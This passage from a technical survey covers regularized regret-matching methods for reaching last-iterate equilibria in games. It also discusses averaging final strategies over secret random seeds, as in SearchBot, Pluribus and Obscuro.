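| 3 | 46.9% | 47.8% | 0.11 |
| 4 | 48.5% | 50.8% | 0.05 |

Each move divides a² + b² by 5, so ten moves bring the pair about 3,000 times closer to the equilibrium. The penalty strength can stay fixed because the penalty is zero when a solution equals its reference.

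The same argument works in every matrix game. If both players shifted from the new solution towards an equilibrium, their combined payoff against each other's current strategies would not fall. Since neither player can gain in the altered game, this shift cannot bring them closer to the reference. At the new solution, the directions to the reference and to the equilibrium therefore form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

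(new distance to equilibrium)² ≤ (old distance)² − (distance the reference moved)²

Ren and colleagues also state that each move reduces the squared distance by at least a fixed amount that depends only on the game and μ. This is false in matching pennies, where a² + b² falls by 0.144, then 0.029, then 0.006. Convergence can be proved without the claim. The gap of the new solution is at most 2μ times the distance the reference moved, and at least c times the remaining distance, where c is the constant from the section on restarts. Each move therefore removes at least a fixed share of the remaining distance, as long as the program solves each altered game exactly.

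### From continuous time to regret matching

Perolat and colleagues introduced this approach to imperfect-information games in 2021, and it became the basis of R-NaD, the algorithm behind the Stratego program DeepNash. According to *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2022), this early theory describes players who adjust their strategies continuously. The theory guarantees convergence to an equilibrium of the original game but gives no rate.

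Liu and colleagues added penalties to CFR. Their algorithm, Reg-CFR, runs a variant of optimistic mirror descent, a relative of optimistic gradient descent-ascent, at every decision point. They proved that the gap shrinks like T^(−1/4) for the best iterate and T^(−3/4) for the average. At these rates, a tenfold reduction in the gap would take 10,000 times as many iterations for the best iterate but only about 22 times as many for the average. Their guarantee for the final strategy covers only perturbed games, where players must act at random with a small probability at every decision point, and it gives no rate.

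Reg-CFR and similar methods weaken the penalty over time instead of moving the reference. Meng, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Solving Games*, argue that convergence slows as the penalty weakens, as it did in matching pennies with μ = 0.1. They prefer a moving reference and attribute the mediocre results of earlier moving-reference methods to multiplicative weights, which solved each altered game too slowly.

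Meng and colleagues' algorithm, RTRM+, uses RM+. It subtracts μ(x(a) − r(a)) from the payoff of each action a, where x is the current strategy and r the reference, and replaces the reference after a fixed number of iterations. Earlier penalties required every action to have a positive probability. RM+ often gives actions probability zero, so they switched to the squared distance between x and r, which is defined for all strategies.

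Rock-paper-scissors shows why the penalty stops RM+ from cycling. Suppose both players use the same strategy x and the reference is uniform. Without a penalty, the three regrets in each round sum to zero. With it, they sum to 3μd², where d is the distance from x to the uniform strategy. The new regrets still lengthen the stored vector, but they now also increase its total, which RM+ divides the vector by to get the next strategy. Near the equilibrium, once the total exceeds (3 + μ²)/(2μ), or about 15 for μ = 0.1, its growth outweighs the lengthening and the strategies move towards the equilibrium.

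Meng and colleagues report that the final strategies of RTRM+ and its CFR version, RTCFR+, were usually 10⁸ times less exploitable than those of RM+ and CFR+ for the same amount of computation. RTRM+ has a convergence proof, but RTCFR+ does not because it leaves out a term that arises when a penalty at one decision point affects the values at earlier ones.

### Choosing when to move

The theory assumes an exact solution of each altered game, but a program stops after a finite number of iterations. Ren and colleagues prove that at least one of the first T strategies is within a distance of order 1/√T of the solution. The last strategy may be much further away, and it becomes the next reference strategy.

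The program therefore uses measured exploitability to decide when to update the reference strategy and how to set the penalty. If the current strategy is at most half as exploitable as the best reference so far, it becomes the new reference immediately and the penalty doubles. If it is only no worse, it becomes the reference after T iterations with the normal penalty. If neither condition is met within 2T iterations, the program updates the reference anyway and halves the penalty. The best version also discounts old regrets, with the DCFR parameters α = 2 and β = 0.

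Ren and colleagues tuned the interval T and the strength μ for each game, using runs a tenth as long as the final ones:

| Game | Fixed schedule: T | Fixed schedule: μ | Adaptive: T | Adaptive: μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10-by-10 matrix games | 10–30 | 0.1–0.5 | 20–40 | 0.05–0.1 |
| Kuhn poker | 5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Leduc poker | 125 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.01 |
| Goofspiel, four cards | 30 | 0.005 | 15 | 0.1 |
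| Liar's dice, six-sided | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The values are for the RM+ and CFR+ versions. With these settings, final strategies in the matrix games reached an exploitability as low as 10⁻¹⁶. The adaptive methods did best in every sequential game except liar's dice. In liar's dice, the reference is updated in every iteration, so it always equals the current strategy. The penalty is therefore zero, and the method is ordinary CFR. All CFR versions solved that game almost exactly within 20 iterations, which Ren and colleagues attribute to a strict equilibrium.

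The best μ for the fixed schedule varies by a factor of 500 across the table. Regret matching has no step size, but a penalty adds a parameter that depends on the scale of the payoffs. The adaptive rule also needs best responses, by default in every iteration, which is infeasible in a large game. The paper's claim of linear convergence assumes that exploitability keeps halving, which no theorem guarantees. Its proof for sequential games relies on the fixed-reduction claim, which matching pennies contradicts.

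GARIP, Savcı's method, uses the running average of the player's own strategies as the reference, so there is no need to choose when to move it. In matrix games, each step of optimistic multiplicative weights ends by moving the strategy a small fraction β of the way towards this average. With default settings (β = 0.02 for GARIP), the gap of the final strategies on the random 10-by-10 games was 0.003 after 5,000 steps, compared with 0.094 for R-NaD. After tuning, the two methods performed about equally well.

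Savcı proved that GARIP converges when it starts near an equilibrium that uses every action. Convergence from any starting point is a conjecture for small β and fails for larger values. In a family of test games with 8 actions per player, runs with β above about 0.1 stalled at a gap of around 0.1, because the strategy and its average settled on the same point that was not an equilibrium. With 12 actions, the threshold fell to 0.02, which is the default β.

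For neural networks, GARIP replaces the running average with an exponential moving average of the network's parameters, which moves a fraction ρ of the way toward the current parameters at each step. This reference lags the current network by about 1/ρ steps. R-NaD uses a snapshot that it replaces every K steps, so its lag ranges from 0 to K − 1 steps. With ρ = 0.01 and K = 200, both lag by about 100 steps on average, but the snapshot's lag reaches 199 steps.

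Savcı tested both on the Coin Game, a small two-player benchmark, by training a new opponent against each finished network and counting a run as collapsed if that opponent came out ahead.

| GARIP: ρ | Collapsed runs | R-NaD: K | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 100 | 0% |
| 0.005 | 25% | 200 | 25% |
| 0.0025 | 50% | 400 | 47% |
| 0.00125 | 75% | 800 | 55% |

Except in the last row, the methods collapse about equally often when their largest lags match, so the difference at common settings comes mostly from how people choose K. Across all the settings tested, the collapse rates are 25% and 32%, which are too close to tell apart. A reference also doesn't help where plain self-play already converges. In Animal Shogi, a small chess-like game, the newly trained opponent won 25% of games against plain self-play and 43% against GARIP.

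These methods don't need to output an average strategy, but they all have to store the reference. In a table-based program, the reference takes as much memory as an average strategy would. Avoiding the average helps more with neural networks, because a program can copy a network exactly, whereas Deep CFR has to train a second network to approximate the average.

### Noisy payoffs

So far the players have seen exact payoffs. In a large game, a program may instead use outcome sampling, playing one game per iteration and estimating all payoffs from it. To keep the estimates correct on average, it divides the observed payoff by the probability of sampling that action and records zero for the others. If an action always has a payoff of 1 and is sampled a third of the time, its estimated payoff is 3 in a third of the iterations and 0 in the rest.

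Sampling noise harms optimistic rules, which use the latest payoffs as a forecast, because two successive estimates can differ completely even if neither player has changed strategy. The noise largely averages out in a long sum of estimates, but the forecast is a single estimate, so its noise never shrinks. Masaka, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, cite earlier experiments in which optimistic methods failed to converge under sampling even in matrix games.

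A penalty depends only on the player's own strategy x and its reference r, so the program can calculate it exactly at each decision point it visits. Penalties at later decision points also affect the value of an earlier action, and these normally have to be estimated. Masaka and colleagues avoid this by adding μ(r(a) − x(a))/x(a) to the payoff of each action a. The expected value of this penalty under x is μ times the sum of r(a) − x(a), which is zero, so later penalties don't change the value of earlier actions. For example, if x = (0.9, 0.1) and r = (0.5, 0.5), the additions are about −0.44μ and 4μ, which become −0.4μ and 0.4μ when weighted by x. The more common penalty, based on the logarithm of r(a)/x(a), has an expected value of about −0.37μ in this example, and estimating it adds noise.

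Masaka and colleagues tested both penalties with multiplicative weights on versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel and liar's dice. They used μ = 0.1 and replaced the reference at a decision point after every 100,000 visits. Ren and colleagues, who used exact payoffs, changed the reference at least every 400 iterations. The longer interval gives the noise time to average out.

Final strategies were less exploitable with either penalty than without one in all the games. The logarithmic penalty was usually slightly better, but the other was clearly better in Leduc poker. In a separate Kuhn poker test, Masaka and colleagues held the reference fixed and matched the two penalties so that they left the same error with exact payoffs. Under sampling, the two performed similarly at the weakest setting, but the penalty with exact cancellation left a much smaller error at the strongest.

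Among time-averaged strategies, those of ordinary CFR and CFR+ were the least exploitable. Adding a penalty to CFR+ improved its final strategy but not its average. The paper contradicts itself on how good CFR+'s final strategy was without a penalty. According to one passage, it was as good as or better than those of the penalised multiplicative weights methods in Leduc poker and liar's dice, but according to another, it was consistently worse. Under sampling, the final strategy also depends on the random seed, so one can average over separate runs instead of over time.

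### Seven thousand training runs

Policy gradient methods train a network to choose actions with high estimated payoffs more often. They usually include a bonus for randomness, which acts much like a penalty for moving away from a fixed uniform reference strategy. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) proposed that these general-purpose methods, when properly tuned, do as well as deep learning methods designed for games.

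They wrote fast programs to compute exact exploitability in five games with 6 to 27 million information sets each: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see the opponent's moves. They then compared seven methods:

- the policy gradient methods MMD, PPO and PPG,
- R-NaD,
- NFSP, based on fictitious play, in which each player learns a best response to the opponent's average strategy,
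- PSRO, which repeatedly adds a best response to a growing pool of strategies and mixes the pool,
- ESCHER, a neural version of CFR that samples without dividing by small probabilities.

For each method and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings with three seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each. That makes 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

The three policy gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the other four beat them. NFSP and R-NaD came close in a few cases, PSRO usually did badly, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. In direct matches, MMD won between 0.19 and 0.52 points per game against ESCHER, where a win is worth one point.

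The results do not mean that averaging is harmful. NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER return averages or mixtures of earlier strategies, while the policy gradient methods return the final network. But R-NaD also returns its final network, and it did not beat them either. ESCHER differs from PPO in much more than its output. For example, it collects data with a uniform strategy, which Rudolph and colleagues think makes it hard to visit the relevant parts of a game often enough. The study did not average the policy gradient runs over time, although averaging helped PPO in Naboulsi's takeover auction.

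ESCHER was also the only CFR-based method, so Deep CFR and the newer neural variants remain untested on these games. Rudolph and colleagues also acknowledge that four of the five games are similar, that the search covered only settings near each method's defaults, and that all methods were still improving after 10 million steps in preliminary tests.

The study provides little evidence about tabular CFR, which does not have to learn from samples with a neural network. Rudolph and colleagues used discounted CFR to compute the near-equilibrium strategy they needed for the direct matches.

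## Averaging strategies across independent runs

Two runs of sampled regret matching usually end with different strategies, because each strategy depends on the actions the program has drawn at random. A pseudorandom number generator produces these draws, and its starting number, the seed, determines all of them. An opponent who knows the program and the seed can repeat the run, obtain the final strategy and play a best response to it. Without the seed, the opponent needs a single reply that does well against the final strategies of all possible runs, which is much harder to find.

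### The hidden seed

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, used this difference to justify an unusual choice in SearchBot, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players write orders for their armies and fleets in secret and reveal them at the same time, so a predictable player does badly. On each turn, SearchBot picks a limited set of plausible actions for every player and assumes that everyone will follow a fixed strategy learned from human games after that turn. That leaves one round of simultaneous choices, which SearchBot solves with 256 to 4,096 iterations of sampled RM.

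In each iteration, every player draws one action. Each player then computes its regrets against the others' draws, comparing every action with its own mixed strategy instead of its own draw. With seven players and 20 actions each, this takes 140 payoff calculations per iteration. Computing exact expected payoffs would take 1.28 billion.

SearchBot then draws its orders from the final strategy. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like a mistake, since the convergence guarantee covers the average and the final strategy is often nearly pure. Their defence is that the opponents cannot know which final strategy they face. Suppose that a run with seed s ends in strategy xₛ, and that each seed has probability p(s). In a two-player matrix game, a column player who chooses y without knowing s leaves the row player with an expected payoff of

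Σₛ p(s) xₛᵀAy = x̂ᵀAy, where x̂ = Σₛ p(s) xₛ

If the program runs once with a secret seed and draws one action from its final strategy, that action has exactly the probabilities in x̂, the expected final strategy. The opponent therefore faces x̂ and can win no more than its exploitability. Averaging the final strategies from finitely many seeds gives an estimate of x̂, but the program doesn't need to compute the estimate or x̂ itself. It can play the time average in a similar way by drawing a random iteration, though it has to save the iterations first.

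Gray and colleagues conjecture that x̂ has low exploitability because the sampled algorithm behaves so randomly.

### Four runs of a small game

A two-action game from an earlier section is small enough to list every run. The row player's payoffs are 2 and −1 in row 1, and −1 and 1 in row 2. In equilibrium, both players choose their first action 40% of the time. Sampled RM gives each action a 50% chance at the start, so the first pair of draws has four equally likely outcomes.

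Suppose the players draw row 1 and column 1. The row player's regrets are (1.5, −1.5) and the column player's are (−1.5, 1.5), so in round 2 they play row 1 and column 2 with certainty. Against column 2, row 2 would have earned 2 more than row 1. The row player's regrets become (1.5, 0.5), so in round 3 it plays row 1 with probability 3/4. The column player's regrets become (−4.5, 1.5), so it plays column 2 again. The other three cases work the same way, and round 2 is always deterministic.

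| Draws in round 1 | Probability of row 1 in round 3 | Probability of column 1 in round 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Row 1, column 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1.50 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Average of the four strategies | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The four gaps average 1.67, while the averaged strategies have a gap of 0.42, lower than that of any single run. The averaged strategies are still not an equilibrium, because the row player chooses row 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4.

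In matching pennies, the expected strategies are the equilibrium strategies after every round. Swapping heads and tails turns each possible run into another equally likely one, so each player shows heads half the time on average across runs. In every run, however, both players use pure strategies by round 2, and these are the most exploitable strategies in the game.

### Why averaging cannot hurt in two-player zero-sum games

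The row player's exploitability is the largest value of v − (Aᵀx)ⱼ over the columns j. Each of these values is linear in x, and the largest of several linear functions is convex. For a convex function, the value at an average is at most the average of the values, so

exploitability of x̂ ≤ Σₛ p(s) × (exploitability of xₛ)

An opponent who knows the seed can pick the best column for each xₛ and wins the amount on the right. Without the seed, the opponent must use the same column against every xₛ and wins the amount on the left. The difference is how much the opponent gains from knowing the seed.

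Researchers can measure the exploitability of a randomised program by averaging the exploitabilities of separate runs, or by averaging the strategies first and then computing the exploitability of the result. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (2018) uses the second method. It calls the first pessimistic because it assumes that the opponent knows the program's random numbers. *Student of Games* reports the minimum, mean and maximum exploitability over 50 seeds, and treats a narrow range as an accurate estimate of the true value. These figures are appropriate when the opponent knows the seed. When the opponent does not, even the minimum can be too high, as the four runs above illustrate.

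### The measurements

To test their conjecture, Gray and colleagues ran sampled RM for 256 iterations on four games. Two were the simplified games that SearchBot solves on the first and second turns of Diplomacy, with 1,024 seeds each. The other two were random matrix games with payoffs between 0 and 1, with 10,000 seeds each. They measured the exploitability of four outputs:

| Output | Diplomacy, turn 1 | Diplomacy, turn 2 | Random 10×10 | Random 100×100 |
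|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of final strategies over seeds | 0.00038 | 0.0077 | 0.019 | 0.063 |
| Average of time averages over seeds | 0.00027 | 0.0074 | 0.035 | 0.092 |
| Time average of a single run | 0.00065 | 0.0140 | 0.078 | 0.225 |
| Final strategy of a single run | 0.00880 | 0.0580 | 0.478 | 0.706 |

The paper defines exploitability as a sum over the players in one place and as an average in another, and does not specify which definition applies here, so only comparisons within a column are reliable.

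In all four games, the final strategy of a single run is the most exploitable output, 3 to 14 times as exploitable as the run's time average. Averaging over seeds reduces the exploitability of final strategies by a factor of 8 to 25, but that of time averages by a factor of only about 2. The averaged final strategies are therefore less exploitable than the time average of a single run in every game.

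That last comparison is not quite fair to the time average, because the figures for single runs assume an opponent who knows the seed, while the averages over seeds assume one who does not. A program that plays the time average of a fresh run also keeps its seed secret, so its opponents face the average of time averages. The first two rows are therefore the right ones to compare when choosing an output. The final strategies are better in both random matrix games, by 46% and 32%, and slightly worse in both Diplomacy games.

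The Diplomacy difference may be an artefact of using finitely many seeds. An average of N random strategies still contains some noise, and because exploitability is convex, this noise tends to raise it. The noise should be roughly 1/√N as large as the deviations of the individual runs. Dividing the exploitability of a single final strategy by √N gives a rough error of 0.0003 and 0.002 in the Diplomacy games, and 0.005 and 0.007 in the matrix games. In the first Diplomacy game, the error could account for most of the measured exploitability of 0.00038. In both Diplomacy games, it is larger than the advantage of the time averages, which vary less between runs and so are less affected.

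In the matrix games, the advantage of the final strategies (0.016 and 0.029) is several times the estimated error, and the error works against them. They probably do better because 256 iterations are too few to make the influence of early strategies on the time average negligible. Every run starts from the same uniform strategy and makes similar early mistakes, so averaging over seeds cannot remove them. Gray and colleagues give a related reason for SearchBot's choice, which is that the average may still give some probability to an action that is not part of any equilibrium.

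The evidence covers only one matrix game of each size and a single run length. Gray and colleagues do not report how exploitability changes with the number of iterations, which would test whether x̂ approaches an equilibrium. Using 1,024 seeds takes about 1,024 times as much computation as one time average, so the paper's other exploitability figures are for the time average, although SearchBot plays the final strategy. No later paper appears to have tested the conjecture directly.

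### Seven players

Convexity and the link between regret and equilibrium both require a two-player zero-sum game. Diplomacy has seven players, so neither applies to the first two columns of the table.

With more than two players, averaging can make good strategies worse. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Both win 2 if they both choose A, both win 1 if they both choose B, and neither wins anything otherwise. A third player who makes no choices pays their winnings, which makes the game zero-sum. If half of all runs end with both players choosing A and the other half with both choosing B, every run has found an equilibrium. But if the two players run the program separately with different seeds, each in effect plays the average strategy, choosing A half the time. Each then earns 0.75 on average and could earn 1 by always choosing A.

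Gray and colleagues were aware that separate runs might find incompatible equilibria. They averaged the strategies of two independent runs on positions from simulated Diplomacy games, and the averaged strategy was about as exploitable as the individual ones. Incompatible equilibria therefore seem to be rare in these simplified games.

Low exploitability is also a weaker assurance with seven players, because it only limits what one player can gain while the other six keep to their strategies. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) shows this with DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy without human game data. DORA decisively beat top human players in a two-player version. In the full game, six copies of DORA easily beat any other program in the seventh seat. But a single DORA playing against six copies of another program did slightly worse than earlier search programs that had used human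 data.

Complete games provide some evidence of SearchBot's exploitability. Two human players who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention played 35 games against six copies of it and scored 5.7% on average, compared with an even share of 14.3%. They scored 22.5% against the fixed strategy learned from human games, without any search. SearchBot chose its orders afresh every turn, so the experts could study its habits but could not predict any particular final strategy.

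In a second test, Gray and colleagues trained a network to imitate SearchBot's moves in self-play games, then trained an opponent to exploit the network. The opponent scored at least 42%, a much worse result than in the first test. Because the games used many different random seeds, the network learned an approximation of SearchBot's average behaviour over seeds. The network also made errors of its own and played worse than SearchBot, so 42% is probably far above what an opponent could score against SearchBot itself.

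### If the expected strategy settles

A short argument partly supports the conjecture for two-player zero-sum games. It is not in Gray and colleagues' paper and does not seem to have been published elsewhere.

Let x̂ₜ be the expected strategy in iteration t, which is the average over all seeds of the row player's strategy in that iteration. If x̂ₜ approaches a fixed strategy x* as t grows, then x* is an equilibrium strategy, for the following reasons.

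1. If x̂ₜ approaches x*, so does the running average (x̂₁ + … + x̂_T)/T, because the early terms lose their weight.
2. This running average is also the average over seeds of the time-averaged strategies, since the order of averaging makes no difference.
3. The regrets of sampled RM grow like √T with high probability, so the expected exploitability of the time-averaged strategy goes to zero.
4. By convexity, averaging the time averages over seeds cannot raise their expected exploitability. The exploitability of the running average therefore also goes to zero, and x* has none.

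The argument applies to any sampled regret minimiser, to linearly weighted averages, and to sequential games in the sequence form. The strategies of individual runs don't have to converge, as long as the proportions of runs near each strategy stop changing.

The argument's weak point is its unproved assumption that x̂ₜ settles. Without it, the argument shows only that the time average of the x̂ₜ is unexploitable, which already follows from the ordinary guarantee. The argument also gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't explain why 256 iterations were enough in Gray and colleagues' tests.

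### When the runs do not average out

Without random sampling, only one run is possible, so the expected final strategy is that run's final strategy, and an opponent who knows the program can compute it. In rock-paper-scissors, RM with exact payoffs and a common non-uniform start keeps the gap at 2/3 or more, and a secret seed would not bring it below 2/3.

A little randomness is not necessarily enough. If the runs cycle around the equilibrium in step, their average cycles too. In a simple model, the strategies of every run circle the equilibrium at a distance r, and the positions of different runs on the circle follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s radians. Their average then lies at a distance of

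r × e^(−s²/2)

from the equilibrium. When s is a tenth of a full turn, 82% of the original distance remains. For a quarter turn the figure is 29%, and for half a turn it is below 1%. The runs must drift apart by a large part of a cycle before averaging them helps much.

Sampling error is a constant source of drift in sampled RM. Each sampled regret equals the exact regret plus a random error with mean zero, and the sum of T such errors is typically of order √T. The accumulated positive regrets that determine the strategy are also at most of order √T, so the random part does not become negligible as the run gets longer. This makes the conjecture plausible for sampled RM but does not prove that the runs spread evenly around the cycle. Averaging 100 samples in every iteration would reduce the errors tenfold and keep the runs in step for longer.

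A secret stopping time can help even if the runs are identical. If a program stops at a random point in the last w of T iterations, the opponent faces the average of those w strategies. For RM+ with simultaneous updates, the proof for weighted averages applies, with weight 0 on all earlier rounds and 1 on the last w, and bounds the gap of this average by

Δ(√m + √n) × √T / w

With 10,000 iterations, stopping at random in the second half gives a bound of 0.02 × Δ(√m + √n), twice the bound for the full average. Stopping at random within the last 10 iterations gives a bound of 10 × Δ(√m + √n), which is more than the largest possible gap. The stopping time must therefore vary by many more than √T iterations for this guarantee to be useful.

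This protection disappears if the opponent learns the seed. In the 10×10 matrix game, exploitability would rise from 0.019 to 0.478. If the program uses the same final strategy in many games, the opponent can also gradually infer it from the program's moves, and a pure strategy in a matrix game is obvious after one or two games. If the program picks its seed from a small set, an opponent who knows the code can compute the strategy for every seed in advance and discard those that do not fit the observed moves.

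*Learning opening books in partially observable games* (2016) uses this idea in a test for Phantom Go, a version of Go in which players cannot see the opponent's stones. The test opponent tries several fixed seeds and keeps the one that does best, which imitates someone who has learned to beat the program.

A program therefore needs a new run for every game. This is practical for a search that takes seconds or minutes, but not for a strategy that takes days to compute. If the program computes a strategy once and plays it thousands of times, the single-run figures apply, and in those the time average is far better than the final strategy.

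### Games with several moves

In a sequential game, the opponent faces a mixture of complete plans, one from each run. A program that computes a full strategy before the game and follows it to the end plays this mixture correctly. Writing down the cross-run average requires weighting each run's strategy at a decision point by that run's own probability of reaching it, as when averaging over iterations.

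Many programs instead solve part of the game again at each turn, using new random numbers, so each solution is unconnected to the run that chose the previous move. This carries the same risk as in the earlier guessing game, where drawing a new iteration at each decision turned an unexploitable mixture into a highly exploitable one.

Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games*, study this problem in a game called Coordinated Matching Pennies. Player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails. A public coin flip then sends player 2 to one of two situations, where player 2 also chooses, and player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 otherwise. Player 2 cannot be exploited if the probabilities of heads in the two situations average one half. Always choosing heads in the first situation and tails in the second is an equilibrium strategy, and so is choosing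 heads or tails with equal probability in both. But combining heads in the first with an equal-probability choice in the second gives heads three quarters of the time, and player 1 can then win 0.5 per game on average by always choosing heads.

A program that solves the game separately in each situation can combine parts of different equilibria into an exploitable strategy. Šustr and colleagues tested this with Online Outcome Sampling, a form of sampled CFR that concentrates its samples on the current situation. They set the initial regrets so that two searches would tend to find different equilibria. Each search produced a strategy with an exploitability of about 0.001, but the combined strategy had an exploitability of 0.17 even after a million iterations. This was despite using time averages rather than final strategies and averaging the results over 30,000 seeds. Averaging over seeds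 removes differences between runs of the same search, but not systematic differences between searches.

Checking such a program is also difficult. Šustr and colleagues describe a toy program for player 2 that chooses heads in the first situation it meets and tails in the other, and stores both choices. Querying it in both situations, in either order, produces a strategy with zero exploitability. In real play, its first choice is always heads, so player 1 always wins the first game. If a program's outputs depend on earlier queries, the strategy obtained by querying it at every decision point may not be the one it plays.

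SearchBot avoids most of this because players reveal all orders at the end of each Diplomacy turn, so everyone knows the whole position when the next search begins. Poker players keep their cards hidden from one betting round to the next, so a search has to account for what earlier bets revealed about them.

### What search programs play

Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, used the final strategy before SearchBot did. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain that the average may retain poor actions that CFR has not fully eliminated. They accept that the final strategy could be more exploitable in principle, but think it is too unpredictable for anyone to exploit in practice. Pluribus won 47.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals, with a standard error of 25.0. This result does not isolate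 the effect of using the final strategy, and the average has no convergence guarantee with six players either.

Pluribus also uses averages in its precomputed strategy for the whole game, which it plays in most first-round situations. This strategy stays the same from hand to hand, so opponents could learn it. For the first betting round, the program stored the average strategy. For later rounds, it saved the current strategy every 200 minutes and averaged the saved copies, which nearly halved the memory it needed.

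The other purpose is to update the beliefs that an outside observer would have about every player's cards, including Pluribus's own. After a search, Pluribus plays the final strategy but updates these beliefs with the weighted average strategy. An observer doesn't know the random numbers, so they cannot tell which final strategy Pluribus used. If that strategy happened to raise with aces and never with kings, updating from it would rule out kings after a raise, which no opponent could conclude. The ideal choice would be the expected final strategy. The time average approximates it with little compute, and how closely depends on whether the expected strategy has settled. ReBeL instead takes the beliefs for its next search from a randomly drawn iteration.

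Pluribus may also search the same betting round twice, for example when an opponent makes a bet of an unexpected size. Brown and Sandholm give the example of two equally good actions, A and B. The first search may always choose A, so Pluribus plays A, and the second may always choose B. The second solution then has no sensible plan for what to do after A, because Pluribus never plays A in that solution. To prevent this, Pluribus fixes the probabilities of the actions it has already taken in the round with its actual cards. The strategies for its other possible hands and for its opponents can still change.

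The Diplomacy programs that followed SearchBot are less informative. In the training procedure of *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), the program searches on each turn and draws an action from the resulting strategy, sometimes adding random exploration. Some versions search with regret matching and others with a variant called DiL-piKL. The pseudocode does not specify whether the program draws from an average or a final strategy.

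Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program, plays the final strategy of PCFR+. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, give two reasons. First, the program stops when its time runs out, and small variations in processor speed change how many iterations it completes. In their view, this already mixes the last few strategies, so the program does not need to average them. Second, other researchers have conjectured that the final strategies of PCFR+ converge. Zhang and Sandholm measured a typical gap of about half a pawn within the part of the game that the program had explored.

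The first reason is weak on its own, because the last few strategies of a long run are usually similar, and the bound above requires a far wider range of stopping times. But Obscuro's searches also vary in other ways. One thread updates the strategies while two others enlarge the game tree, so the order of their work depends on timing. When few positions carry over from the previous search, the program adds positions chosen at random from all those that fit its observations. Its final strategies can therefore differ more between runs than if only the stopping time varied.

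Obscuro also limits its randomness. It mixes among at most three actions, and only if the search rates its strategy as safe. Any action except the most likely one must have had a positive probability throughout the second half of the search. All remaining probability goes to the most likely action. Zhang and Sandholm introduced these rules to keep brief fluctuations of PCFR+ from affecting the move, and found that they improved play considerably.

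The rules make each run's strategy purer, so most of the unpredictability may have to come from differences between runs. Over 10,000 games against itself, Obscuro opened as White with d4 in 66.4% of games and c4 in 29.6%. It played e4, Nc3, c3 or Nf3 in the remaining 4%. A single search can mix at most three moves, so searches from the same starting position must have produced different strategies. These frequencies directly estimate the program's average first-move strategy across runs. Zhang and Sandholm did not measure how exploitable that average is, which would be very difficult in a game of this size.
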